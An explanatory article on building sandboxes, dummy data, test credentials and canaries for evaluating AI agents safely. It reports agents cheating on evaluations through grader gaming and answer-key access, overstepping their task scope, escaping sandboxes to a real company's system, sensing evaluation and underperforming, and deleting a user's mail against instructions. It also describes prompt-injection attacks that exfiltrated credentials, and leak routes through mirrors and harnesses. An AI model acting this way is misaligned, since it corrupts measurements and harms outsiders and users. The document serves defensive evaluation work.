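# Sandboxed and test-account evaluation of AI systems: how to probe capabilities and weaknesses without exposing real data

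## What a sandboxed evaluation is and what it protects

A sandboxed evaluation tests an AI system inside an isolated computing environment, called a sandbox, usually with invented files, accounts and services in place of real ones. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers run these tests on AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that take actions in a loop until a task ends. Testing an agent that can run code, send email or browse the web means letting it do those things, which can leak data, break machines or reach people outside the test. The sandbox lets the agent take these actions and is meant to contain their effects.

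*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) requires a technical sandbox to have isolation, monitoring, a way to intervene, and a preserved record. A regulatory sandbox, of the kind the EU AI Act provides for, is instead a legal arrangement in which a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a company wants to test an office assistant that can read and send mail, open documents in a file store and make payments. The tester instructs it to pay this week's invoice from the printing firm. The model produces only text, but some of that text consists of tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format, for instance to search the mailbox for "invoice". The harness, the software that runs the test, passes this request to the mail tool, returns the result to the model and keeps a record. The model reads the invoice, calls the file store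 to compare it with the purchase order, calls the payment tool, and reports that it has paid. One attempt by one agent at one task is called a run.

The model normally stays outside the sandbox. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that Inspect, AISI's open-source testing framework, also runs outside and sends commands in. In an example from AISI's manual page *Sandboxing*, the task asks whether a file called "bar.txt" exists in the current directory. The test's author has supplied that file, which contains the word "hello", as a very simple piece of dummy data. The code for the tool that lists files runs with the rest of the evaluation, and only the directory listing happens inside the sandbox.

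Testing answers requires a question, a response and a way to mark it. If the tester had only asked the office assistant which invoice was due, a mistake would have been a wrong sentence, but with the payment tool attached, a mistake can move money, and the agent's next step builds on it. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) argue in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* that many existing evaluation practices suit such systems badly for similar reasons: agents act over time, in changing surroundings, towards open-ended goals.

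The agent's closing report is also weak evidence. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by announcing a booking. The tester should judge success by whether the reservation exists in the database. This requires a test environment whose state can change, and the tester must inspect that state after each run and reset it before the next. In some internal tests, Anthropic had not cleared the version history of earlier runs, and its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading it.

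An agent's results also vary between runs of the same task. If it succeeds in 75% of attempts, the chance that it succeeds in all of three attempts is 0.75³, or about 42%. This figure matters to a company that wants its assistant to pay the right invoice every time. The chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, which matters to a tester who wants to know whether an agent could ever break into a network.

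Singh and colleagues write the whole apparatus as a tuple, S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R). For the office assistant:

- U is the system under test, here the assistant.
- E is the environment, an invented company with its mail, files and bank.
- B is the boundary around them.
- C is the set of inputs the tester can vary, such as the wording of an invoice.
- M is the monitoring.
- I is the means of intervening, such as a switch that ends the run when a message heads for a real address.
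- A is the preserved record.
- R is the residual risk, whatever the controls fail to cover.

This is more bookkeeping than theory, but it makes gaps easy to spot. For example, many tests have a good E but very little under I.

### What a test can damage

The evaluator's own machines and data are the most directly exposed. When AISI released its toolkit, it said its main concern was accidental damage to infrastructure, and that it was increasingly running tests in which the task is to escape the sandbox. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes the system the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses to train and test agents, also reports that in daily operation one agent's actions can damage the environment it shares with other tasks.

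The easiest way to make a test of an email agent realistic is to use someone's real mailbox, which puts personal data at risk. Every message the agent opens goes to the model and into the run's log, where any reviewer can read it. The mailbox also contains messages from other people, and the owner's consent does not cover them. *AgentBay* (2025), which describes a commercial-style sandbox for agents, warns that an agent operating freely on a real device may access contacts and photos or trigger payments.

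An agent with a path to the internet can affect outsiders, who never agreed to take part and usually have no idea that a test is running. This happened in July 2026, when, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in one of its own tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Finally, the test's own result needs protection, because an agent that finds the answer key has not shown the skill being tested. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task's designers meant to measure and what they built. It distinguishes solution contamination, where the agent comes across information that gives away the solution, such as a published walkthrough, from grader gaming, where the agent satisfies the automatic scorer without doing what the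 task was for. A written exam offers few chances to cheat, but NIST, CAISI's parent agency, observes that the ability to execute code gives an agent many.

Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old records for successes that depended on cheating, and the rates they report are lower bounds. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks (security exercises in which the agent must break into a designated machine and retrieve a hidden string), they found such successes in 0.3% of records. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, contamination accounted for 0.1% and grader gaming for 0.2%. The figure was 4.8% on an internal set built around known software flaws, where the scorer gave credit to runs that had never used the flaw in question.

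AISI counted attempts instead of successes, and its results are much more worrying. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model examined sometimes tried to step outside the scope of its task, meaning the systems and actions the testers had authorised, or to break an explicit rule. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the number of models as five and the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as 14.1%. The attempt figures are compatible with the success figures, since most attempts may fail and the tasks differ. AISI reviews its records by hand, which takes significant time, and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published results.

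A model that escapes its sandbox can harm outsiders and distort the evaluation's result at the same time. According to OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, as summarised in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, models left their test environment and compromised another company's live production system to obtain the test solutions. An open network connection exposes both outside systems and test answers to the model, so a tight boundary protects the measurement as well as the public.

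### Why the safeguards come off

A chatbot that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one. The working notes *Thinking about propensity evaluations*, from early 2024, give the example of GPT-3.5, which usually declined to produce harmful content but produced it for users who got around its safeguards. A tester who mistakes refusal for inability will underestimate what the model can do for a determined attacker, who will not stop at the first refusal.

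Testers therefore try to get the most out of a model before they measure it, which they call elicitation. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), an EU code for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, defines elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model's capabilities so that testers can measure the full range someone could attain. The code's signatories must match the level of elicitation that potential misusers could manage, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). They must also give qualified outside evaluators access to the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations, according to the institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). AISI runs its cyber tests with developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity,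 switched off.

In ordinary use, several safeguards help prevent an agent from causing accidents: trained refusals, filters, account limits, and a person who confirms payments. For a capability test, evaluators deliberately remove some of these, and in a cyber test they also instruct the agent to break into something. The test environment then has to provide the protection. AISI drew this conclusion after its own incident: "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries." Results obtained without safeguards are also an estimate of what a capable misuser could extract, and a poor guide to what an ordinary customer will encounter.

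### Three purposes, and what each needs to be real

Removing safeguards makes sense only in capability tests, which measure what an agent can do. Propensity tests measure what it tends to do when it has several options, and weakness tests examine how other people can misuse or mislead it. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, illustrates the difference between capability and propensity with a system that can write malicious code on request but never does so unprompted. Its coding skill and its restraint have to be measured separately.

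A capability test must be as difficult as the real task. Invented invoices can test whether the office assistant can reconcile two hundred invoices, provided they are as untidy as the ones a real accounts department receives. It does not matter much if the model recognises the test, so long as it performs as well as it can. However, a model that detects an evaluation may underperform, which the EU code's definition of deception expressly covers.

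A propensity test must give the assistant a real choice, with some reason to overstep, an opportunity to do so, and no cue that the stakes are fake. The last condition is the hardest to meet with stand-ins. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release for an international expert assessment, warns that some models can now tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly. The training that shapes the model's conduct must also stay in place, because the test measures that conduct.

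Weakness tests need to reproduce the channels through which a stranger's text reaches the assistant and the permissions the assistant holds in real use, with the defences its operator will use switched on. The tester can play the attacker, and the victim can be fictional. For example, a test of whether a hostile email can make the assistant send out the payroll file can use invented names in the file, but the assistant must be able to open and send it.

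The categories overlap in practice. AISI's figures on cheating came from capability tests, but they describe a propensity. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the EU code also treats a model's affordances as a source of risk, separate from its capabilities and propensities. Affordances are roughly what a model's surroundings let it do, and in a sandbox the tester decides them.

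### What a stand-in costs

Each safeguard removes a hazard but may also remove something the test was meant to measure. Invented mail protects the people who wrote the real mail, but it may lack the volume and contradictions of a real inbox. A simulated payment tool cannot lose money, but it may lack the fraud check that would stop a bad payment. Cutting off the internet protects outsiders, but it also prevents the AI system from downloading software that a human attacker would use.

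An accident in February 2026 shows how an assistant that behaves well in a test account can still fail on real data. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had tried OpenClaw, an autonomous assistant, on what she called a toy inbox, and it had behaved well. She then gave it her full mailbox, with instructions to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. Instead, it began deleting mail rapidly, and she had to run to her computer to stop it, as Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she explains that the size of the real mailbox triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long history to fit the model's limited working memory, and that her instruction was lost in the process. She was not certain this was the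 whole explanation. She had earlier deleted the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find, but thought she might have missed something.

If her explanation is right, the toy inbox failed as a test mainly because it was small, not because its messages were invented. Several thousand invented messages could have exposed the same fault without putting real data at risk. A test can be realistic in some ways and not in others, so the tester has to guess which properties of the real system matter, and can easily overlook one.

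Existing tests differ widely in how real their environments are, and none has the right setup for every evaluation. According to a comparison in *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test set for office agents, SHADE-Arena uses only synthetic data from simulated tools. OS-Harm runs genuine office applications on a virtual machine. *DEPUTYBENCH* builds a fictional company out of five to seven small purpose-built services for each test. LivePI gives a real agent live mail, chat, web access and a wallet, all under the testers' control.

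Testers can always document how the test environment differs from the real world, which the EU code suggests as one way to show that results carry over. Singh and colleagues propose the stricter rule that a claim about deployment is only as strong as the weakest piece of evidence it needs. Under this rule, a perfect score with a simulated payment tool is very little evidence about real payments if nobody has compared the simulation with the bank's own system.

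### The kinds of evidence

Different kinds of evidence about sandboxed testing support different conclusions. Engineering documents describe what a boundary should permit and block, but they cannot establish that it will hold when an agent tries to get past it. Benchmarks built on simulated services give rates that other researchers can reproduce and compare across models, but those rates describe only the simulation in which they were measured. Anthropic cautions that automated tests of this sort can create false confidence when they do not match real use.

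Controlled experiments on realism change one feature of a test and hold the rest fixed. They are the best way to find out whether a model behaves differently because it has detected that it is being tested. Field tests through live accounts show how real services respond, including in ways that simulations don't reproduce, but samples are smaller, conditions change from week to week, and people who aren't part of the test are nearby.

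Of these sources, only incident reports describe unplanned harm. They can prove that a failure is possible and trace it to a decision in the test's design. They are poor evidence of how often failures happen, because investigators look hardest where a problem has already been flagged, and the organisation whose test failed often writes the report. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour in its own incident is in other contexts.

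## How the boundary around a test is built

An agent test needs a boundary because nobody can foresee everything the agent will do. AISI built its toolkit on the assumption that testers cannot reliably predict which tools a model will need, how well it will use them, or whether it will pursue goals of its own. Engineers therefore set limits that apply to every action, including ones they did not expect.

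The model's training is a poor substitute for limits on files and network traffic. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude harmful instructions. In 24 of 25 attempts, Claude sent login credentials to an outside address. The instructions did not look suspicious because they came from the user, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would have prevented this.

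### Tools, host and network

AISI's sandboxing protocol classifies isolation along three axes, each of which can range from closed to open. For the office assistant, the steps might look like this:

- **Tooling** is what the model can call, and whether it can execute code. The assistant might have no tools, a fixed set of mail and payment functions, or a command line on which it can run any program it writes.
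- **Host** is how well the setup protects the machine underneath. The assistant's commands might run in a virtual machine, in a container, or directly on the tester's computer.
- **Network** is which outside systems the agent can contact. It might have no connection, an allowlist of named destinations, or the whole internet.

Tight restrictions on one axis can sometimes justify looser ones on another. An assistant with three fixed functions cannot run code against the host, so a container is probably enough. But a virtual machine with open internet access protects the tester's machine but not outsiders. AISI's *Engineering Playbook* describes the aim as matching containment to the risk of the work.

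METR's *Isolation Levels* describes two settings that each bundle these choices. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, built its testing platform, Hawk, on top of Inspect. Both settings start with no internet access. Under "standard", the agent usually works in an ordinary container, and the task's own files can open network access. Under "strict", Hawk removes most of the container's special privileges, separates it from the host's operating system, and lets only the person launching the evaluation choose the permitted destinations. This last rule is useful because testers often run tasks that someone else wrote. If Hawk cannot apply one of the strict controls, it blocks the run from starting rather than using a weaker sandbox.

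### What happens during a tool call

Inspect treats any command as it treats the file listing described earlier. Suppose the office assistant has a command line, and the model asks to search the invoice folder for a duplicate:

1. Inspect can pass this tool call to an approver, which is a rule or a person that accepts, changes or rejects it. AISI's *Extensions* also allows for a mixture, in which a person reviews only selected calls.
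2. Inspect runs the tool's code in its own main process, outside the sandbox. That code sends the search command into the sandbox.
3. The sandbox executes the command on the files it holds and returns the output. Inspect records the output and passes it to the model.
4. After the run, the scorer checks the result, and Inspect deletes the sandbox. The next attempt gets a new one.

Willison (2026), a software developer, calls this arrangement the external sandbox pattern. It keeps the log and the key used to bill model usage where the agent can't reach them. Anthropic at first did the opposite in Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work, and ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine. Any failure during startup made the product unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's control loop outside and left code execution inside. One advantage of the old design was that no program outside the virtual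 machine had the authority to grant exceptions.

The external pattern requires a trustworthy harness. AISI expects that sandboxed agents may one day try to attack Inspect's code from inside the sandbox, and says it is considering defences.

The split also makes it easy to misjudge what a network block covers. AISI warns that turning off the sandbox's network does not affect tools that run outside the sandbox, such as web search, or custom tool code that contacts the internet. Some model providers offer web search and code execution on their own servers, and METR advises testers to treat enabling these tools as granting network access.

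When a tester supplies no configuration file, Inspect generates one that turns the network off. A custom file completely replaces the generated one, and Docker, the container software, allows outbound internet access by default. A tester who writes a file only to raise the memory limit will therefore connect the agent to the internet unless the file also turns the network off.

Shared folders are another weak point because an agent that can write to a folder on the host might change the configuration of later runs. Inspect therefore blocks writable host folders unless the tester explicitly allows them. Inspect's "local" option provides no sandbox and runs commands in the same file system as the evaluation. AISI says to use it only inside another sandbox, and Hawk rejects it.

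### Containers and virtual machines

Containers and virtual machines differ mainly in what they share with the host, most importantly the kernel, the core of an operating system. Programs need the kernel to open files, send data or start other programs, and code that takes over a kernel controls everything running on it.

A container is a group of programs that the host's kernel keeps apart from the others. It starts quickly and uses few resources, but every container on the machine depends on that one kernel. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, while a program called a hypervisor divides up the real hardware. An agent that takes over this inner kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. A micro virtual machine is a stripped-down version that starts faster. The program gVisor is a middle option between containers and virtual machines. It handles a container's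 requests itself instead of passing them directly to the host's kernel.

| Setup | Kernel that handles the agent's requests | What it shares with the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | Kernel and hardware | Weakest separation |
| Container with gVisor | A substitute that runs as a program on the host | Hardware, and the host's kernel indirectly | No graphics processors on METR's platform |
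| Micro virtual machine | Its own | Hardware | No graphics processors on METR's platform; some software fails |
| Full virtual machine | Its own | Hardware | Slower start and more memory |

According to University of Cambridge guidance on one micro virtual machine product, an agent inside the virtual machine cannot access host files outside the current project, programs running on the host, or secrets the user has not explicitly passed in.

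A test in which the model only answers questions needs no sandbox. For tests with tools, AISI offers Docker containers as the easy starting point, Kubernetes (software that manages many containers) for more complex environments, and full virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. METR recommends its strict setting for every evaluation that can run under it. This is a sensible default because a tester may not know beforehand which tasks will lead an agent to try to cross the boundary.

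Tests of whether an agent can escape its sandbox need the most protection. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that advanced models have broken out of some badly configured containers. AISI ran each container inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that escaped the container still could not reach real infrastructure.

Stronger isolation can change what the test measures. One of METR's micro virtual machine settings records every program before letting it start. With half a processor, a test loop on this setting started about 35 programs a second, compared with about 410 on a setting that does not wait for the record. An agent with a time limit could score worse simply because its programs start more slowly.

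Tests of AI research skills often need graphics processors, which none of METR's hardened options can provide. A tester can make an exception, but that part of the test then runs in an ordinary container on the host's kernel. This weaker isolation is a problem because evaluators would especially want to contain an agent that can train models. To compensate, METR suggests blocking internet access, monitoring more closely, requiring human approvals or using dedicated machines.

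Isolation also hides the agent from whoever is supposed to watch it. Anthropic's corporate customers found that their security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so administrators had only the logs they could collect afterwards. A tester therefore has to build monitoring into the boundary. METR's Kata micro virtual machines, for example, record all traffic across the boundary and shut down when it exceeds about 8 GiB.

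### Limiting tools and credentials

The office assistant can empty the test company's bank account without ever leaving its sandbox. In METR's words, isolation "bounds where the agent can go, not what it does." Testers limit the actions themselves by restricting each tool:

- A **read-only** tool lets the assistant search and open mail but change nothing.
- A **draft-only** tool accepts an email or payment order and stores it for the tester, without sending it.
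- A **capped** tool works normally up to a limit, such as £500 per payment or 20 messages per run.

Cowork applies the same idea to folders, which a user can share as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. In Summer Yue's accident, a delete function that could only draft deletions would have given her a list of messages to approve, even after the assistant lost her instruction to wait.

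These limits work only if the tool or the service behind it enforces them, since an agent can ignore its instructions. Asking a person to approve each action is less dependable than it sounds. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the number of requests grew.

Restricted tools suit capability tests better than propensity tests. A tester measuring capability can score a drafted payment as easily as a completed one. A propensity test has to give the assistant an opportunity to overstep, so the tester can provide a payment tool that appears complete but connects to an invented bank.

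Test credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, should expire soon, work for only one run, and permit only what the task requires. Cowork keeps the user's credentials on the host and gives each session a token with reduced permissions. Anthropic can cancel that token without affecting the user's access.

Never giving the agent the credential is safer still. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a proxy, a program that relays network requests, which sits outside the sandbox and adds the key to requests that the tester's rules allow. The agent can then use the service but has no key to copy. AISI describes a similar setup for model access, in which Inspect itself never receives the real key.

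Runs should not share credentials either. If two runs use the same mailbox, the second may find messages that the first one sent, and its result is no longer independent. Evaluators also cannot tell from the service's log which run made a payment, and cancelling the credential after an accident stops both runs. A minor example is METR's platform, where tasks launched together share one token for reaching the model, so METR can block the provider's web search for the whole group but not for a single task.

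### Drawing what the agent can reach

An agent with no direct connection to the internet may still reach it through another machine. Drawing the system as a graph makes such routes visible. Each machine, service or account is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first can send something that the second will act on or pass along. The boundary holds only if no path of arrows leads from the agent's machine to a node outside the test's scope.

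Take a cyber test with four nodes:

- *A* is the agent's machine.
- *T* is the target it has permission to attack.
- *M* is a package mirror, a server that supplies software for installation.
- *I* is the public internet, which is out of scope.

The tester has drawn arrows from *A* to *T* and from *A* to *M*. There is no arrow from *A* to *I*, so a check of the agent's own machine will find no direct internet access. However, the mirror downloads missing packages from the internet, which adds an arrow from *M* to *I*. The boundary has failed because the agent can now reach *I* in two steps, through *M*.

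The tester can fix this by filling the mirror before the test and then disconnecting it. This removes the arrow from *M* to *I*, so *R(A)* contains only *T* and *M*. An agent has a reason to look for such a route if it leads to the test answers, as it did in OpenAI's incident of July 2026.

A request to download something can carry information out in its address, as METR points out about its own read-only proxy. A mirror that only passes on requests for packages may therefore still let data out, even though it offers less than full internet access. Because an arrow shows that a connection exists but not how much can travel along it, a tester should count it as open until someone has checked what it can carry.

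Anthropic treats each allowlist entry as permission to use everything the destination offers, a lesson it learned from a flaw in Cowork that an outside party reported. Cowork's allowlist permitted traffic to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to work. Those servers also accept file uploads to any customer's account, and the allowlist checked a request's destination but not whose account it used. A user's files could therefore end up in a stranger's account. Anthropic now lets through only requests that carry the session's own token.

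Shared settings can open connections the tester didn't intend. On METR's platform, if a task gives one machine full internet access, every other machine in the same sandbox gets it too, except those with networking switched off entirely. METR advises putting scorers and reference solutions on machines without networking, which the harness can still reach through a separate channel.

The harness is the hardest component to place in relation to the boundary. It reads whatever the sandbox returns, and METR's version has open internet access because it must contact the model and install software. This gives the agent's machine a path to the internet through the harness, and a strict rule against such paths would exclude almost every test of a remotely hosted model. Testers accept the path on the condition that the harness treats the agent's output as text to record and forward, and never runs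 it as commands. That condition is an assumption about the harness's code, and the test's documentation should state it.

Records of a test can also form a path. After the February exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the harmful instructions in an internal chat channel, and then someone noticed that some of the company's agents read that channel. The graph also doesn't cover what an agent can infer without contacting anyone. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an agent that worked out the name of the organisation testing it.

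### How much extra layers help

Any single control can fail, so testers combine several. Suppose a test has three controls, each of which fails in 1 run in 100, and an agent escapes only if all three fail in the same run. If the failures are independent, the chance of an escape is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in a million per run. Over 10,000 runs, the expected number of escapes is 0.01.

Now suppose that each layer fails as often as before, but a tenth of its failures come from a shared cause that disables all three layers together. This cause alone produces an escape in 1 run in 1,000, and independent failures add almost nothing to that rate. The expected number of escapes over 10,000 runs rises a thousandfold, from 0.01 to about 10.

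A shared kernel can make several protections fail together. If the host's kernel enforces a container's file permissions, memory limits and network rules, an agent that takes over the kernel defeats all of them. Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's virtual machine, but only two operate outside the inner kernel and would survive an agent gaining full control of it. Runs that share a configuration file can also fail together, because a mistake in the file affects all of them.

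The figure of 1 in 100 is also optimistic for some layers. Anthropic's automatic check on Claude Code's actions catches about 83% of overeager behaviour, so it misses about 17 in 100. Failure rates also rise when attackers can keep trying. On a benchmark of attempts to mislead an agent with hostile text, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single try, but 5–6% of the time when they could make 100 tries and adapt. Multiplying failure rates is therefore most useful for comparing designs, and a tester who gets a result of 1 in a million should look for the shared cause that the calculation left out.

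Anthropic's experience suggests checking custom-built components first. The proxy Anthropic wrote itself failed, while the hypervisor and gVisor, which many outside experts have attacked and repaired over the years, proved dependable.

### Checks before a run

A configuration file records how the tester intended the boundary to work, so someone has to test whether it does. AI Engineer, a site for developers, recommends writing each part of the boundary as a claim with the evidence it requires. For the claim "no direct network traffic leaves the sandbox", the evidence would be a failed attempt to send some.

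The tester can take the list of machines from the graph and work through it:

1. From every machine, try destinations that should be out of reach, including a public website, the host, the organisation's internal services and another run's sandbox.
2. Try each public destination by name and by numerical address. A software vendor's guide, Aident's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation*, warns that a filter may block a web request while the lookup of the site's name still gets out.
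3. Try the destinations that the agent is supposed to reach, and confirm that they answer.
4. Start the run only if every result matches the graph.

In the four-node example, testing from every machine reveals that the package mirror can reach the internet. A test from only the agent's machine would correctly show that the internet is unreachable from there. The tester also has to decide what counts as a refusal. In one of METR's setups, the proxy accepts a connection before it has contacted the destination, so a simple scan finds every port open. Only a reply from the destination proves that the traffic got through.

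METR does not yet run an automatic test of this kind before a sensitive evaluation. It relies on the platform's structural controls and asks users to read the final network settings to confirm that they list only the intended destinations. This will catch a mistaken entry but will not reveal what a permitted server passes on.

The results can also go out of date. AISI notes that the contents of a container image, the software package from which a container starts, can change under the same name when its publisher releases an update. Testers can specify an exact version, and should repeat the checks when they change it.

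Testers also need to check the list of permitted destinations because a missing site can make an agent score below its actual ability. If a tester leaves a necessary site off the list for a strict METR run, Hawk reports no error, but the agent's connections fail and it may be unable to install its tools.

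## Dummy files, invented people and test credentials

The boundary around a test controls where data can go, and the choice of data determines how much harm follows if the boundary fails. If a payroll file lists only invented staff, it can end up on the public internet without hurting anyone. Testers can make such a file in different ways:

- **Invented data**: someone writes every record from scratch, by hand or with a program.
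- **Synthetic data**: a program learns statistical patterns from real records and generates new records that follow them. Some people use this term for invented data too.
- **De-identified data**: someone takes real records and removes the names, addresses and other identifiers.

Invented data is the safest because no real person's record went into it. People tend to make it too tidy. A tester can reduce this problem by collecting statistics from a real mailbox, such as the number of messages, their typical length and the share with attachments, and inventing messages to match.

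Synthetic data is useful when the relationships between values matter. If the office assistant has to spot payroll errors, pay should depend on grade and length of service roughly as it does in a real company, which is hard to invent convincingly. De-identified data also keeps the rest of the original records, including misspellings and contradictions. However, both are derived from real people's records and can still reveal those people.

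### How synthetic records reveal real people

Stadler and colleagues (2020) measured this risk in *Synthetic Data* using two datasets, Texas and Adult. Their attacker sees only the synthetic records and tries to work out whether a particular person's record was among the real ones. Learning this alone can harm that person, for example if the real records were disciplinary cases.

The researchers ran this contest repeatedly for each person they targeted and calculated a score called privacy gain. A score of 1 means that releasing synthetic data instead of the real data fully protects that person against the attack, and 0 means it makes no difference.

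The attacks targeted both randomly chosen people and outliers, whose records differ sharply from the rest. On the Texas data, with a generator called CTGAN, one of the attacks left three of the five outliers with a privacy gain below 0.3. One outlier's gain on CTGAN's output was consistently below 0.005, so the synthetic data gave that person almost no protection. *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (2023) points out that the five randomly chosen people had close to perfect protection, and concludes that the average person is at little risk.

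The study has too few targets to show how many people synthetic data fails to protect, only that it sometimes fails. The average is also the wrong measure for a payroll, because the managing director's salary is probably the outlier and the one a journalist or competitor would most like to know.

Some synthetic data generators create each new record by blending a real record with its nearest neighbours. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) tested whether an attacker could match these blends to the real records behind them. Random guessing would succeed about once in 450 tries on the smallest of three datasets and once in 20,000 on the largest. The attack succeeded orders of magnitude more often on all three. Blending more neighbours generally made matching harder, but records from SMOTE, a popular method, remained highly vulnerable. *Neighborhood Watch* questions whether such data counts as anonymous.

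The usual remedy is differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record can change the output much. *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic* (Mustaquim, 2025) reports measurable leakage even from generators trained this way. The attack finds clusters in the synthetic data and uses the area around each one as a stand-in for real records. This result is consistent with differential privacy's guarantee, which limits what any one record contributes but does not hide patterns that many people share. Those patterns can still be confidential. For example, a synthetic payroll might accurately show what a company pays its sales team without exposing any particular salesperson.

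### Records with the names removed

Text often contains enough detail to identify someone even after names are removed. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, a 2026 study by Li, examined anonymised interviews that Anthropic had published about how professionals use AI. According to *AgentDoxx* (2026), Li compared 24 transcripts that mentioned specific research projects with published papers and identified 6 of the people. Another team identified 9 of 33 scientists in the same collection.

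These rates of about a quarter apply to scientists whose work is on public record, and would probably be lower for people with less public information about them. But a company's mailbox contains many similar clues, such as project names, client visits and job titles that only one person holds. *AgentDoxx* also cites earlier work in which a few card transactions or location points were enough to single someone out.

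The agent being tested may itself identify people in de-identified data. *AgentDoxx* describes research in which models inferred people's identities during ordinary analysis without being asked. An assistant with web search might therefore work out who wrote a de-identified email and name them in its report. De-identified mail is a poor choice for any agent that can search the web, and invented mail should be the default for other agents.

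### Names that belong to nobody

Invented people need email addresses, and an address that someone makes up may already belong to a stranger. If the assistant's mail gets out of the sandbox, the stranger receives it. Eastlake and Panitz (1999), in *Reserved Top Level DNS Names*, list four endings that are permanently off limits for real sites:

- **.test** is for testing software that looks up internet names.
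- **.example** is for documentation and examples.
- **.invalid** is for names that should obviously fail.
- **.localhost** refers to the machine itself, and using it for anything else causes conflicts.

The names example.com, example.net and example.org are also reserved. Eastlake and Panitz warned that test software "can escape and end up being run against the global operational DNS", the system that translates internet names into addresses. If that happens, messages sent to a reserved name have no real recipient.

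*IPv4 Address Blocks Reserved for Documentation* (Arkko, Cotton and Vegoda, 2010) describes three blocks of 256 numerical addresses, beginning 192.0.2, 198.51.100 and 203.0.113, that are also set aside for examples and should never appear on the public internet. Evaluators can use them in text, such as an invented server log in the assistant's file store. The machines in the sandbox need ordinary private addresses, because the documentation blocks are not for local use.

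Testers should check the official list of reserved addresses instead of copying addresses from old examples. Some old examples use addresses beginning 128.66, but nobody reserved that block, and a real network can now use it.

North American authorities set aside the telephone numbers 555-0100 to 555-0199 for fiction, and the UK regulator Ofcom publishes a list of numbers for television and radio drama. Payment processors supply test card numbers that work only in their test systems. An expired bank card is not a safe substitute, because issuers often reuse its number with a new expiry date, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024). The council makes each company responsible for confirming that its test numbers cannot be used to make a payment.

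Reserved names make a test less realistic. A model has probably seen example.com many times in training and may take it as a sign of a test. Some testers therefore prefer plausible, unreserved names, but in one of the 2026 incidents, a fictional company's name matched a real domain.

Software packages carry a similar risk. If an invented project in the file store requires an invented package, an agent that can run code may try to install it. Installation tools normally look in a public registry, so if someone has already published a package under that name, a stranger's code will run in the sandbox. Even if the name is unused when the project is written, someone could publish a package under it later.

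Before the first run and each later batch, the tester should look up every invented company, domain and package in the live registries, in case a real one already exists. Buying the domain is cheap and stops anyone else from taking it. For packages, the tester can fill a mirror before the test and then disconnect it, so that the test never uses the public registry. Testers sometimes instead use a name server inside the sandbox to direct the invented domain to a test machine. This works only as long as no traffic leaves the sandbox, because everywhere else the same name leads to the domain's real owner.

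### Canaries

A canary is a unique string or credential that the tester plants in the data and looks for elsewhere. To plant one in a payroll file, the tester generates a random code, enters it as a staff reference number, and records its file and run. After the run, a program searches the outgoing mail, web requests and uploads for the code. Twelve random characters from a set of 32 allow more than a billion billion combinations, so a chance match is very unlikely.

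If a file's canary code turns up in an outgoing email, something from that copy of the file reached the email. The code doesn't show who moved it, because the harness may have copied it into a log or a reviewer may have pasted it into a report. Using a different code for each file and run narrows down the source, and the run's record should show which action sent it.

A missing canary is much weaker evidence that nothing leaked. An agent could leak the salaries without the staff reference, round the figures, or describe them in words. It could also send the data over a channel that nobody searches. Before the first run, the tester should send a canary through each monitored channel to confirm that the search finds it. A distinctive salary, such as £41,873, can also act as a canary.

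A canary can also be a fake password that opens nothing and raises an alert when someone tries it. The alert only detects attempts to use the password, so an agent could send it to an outsider without setting off the alert. If the tester copies a real configuration file to make the decoy convincing, the tester has to remove every working key from the copy.

### A test of the office assistant

Suppose the tester wants to know whether hidden instructions in an incoming message can make the office assistant leak salaries. This is a weakness test, so the assistant keeps its usual defences and permissions, including the ability to open and send the payroll file. The tester asks it to find the delivery date in the printing firm's latest email and reply to confirm it. Another message, apparently from a courier, mentions the same delivery and contains an instruction to send the payroll file to an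 outside address.

The tester prepares the following:

- **Mailbox**: 3,000 invented messages covering six months, including long threads, duplicates and newsletters.
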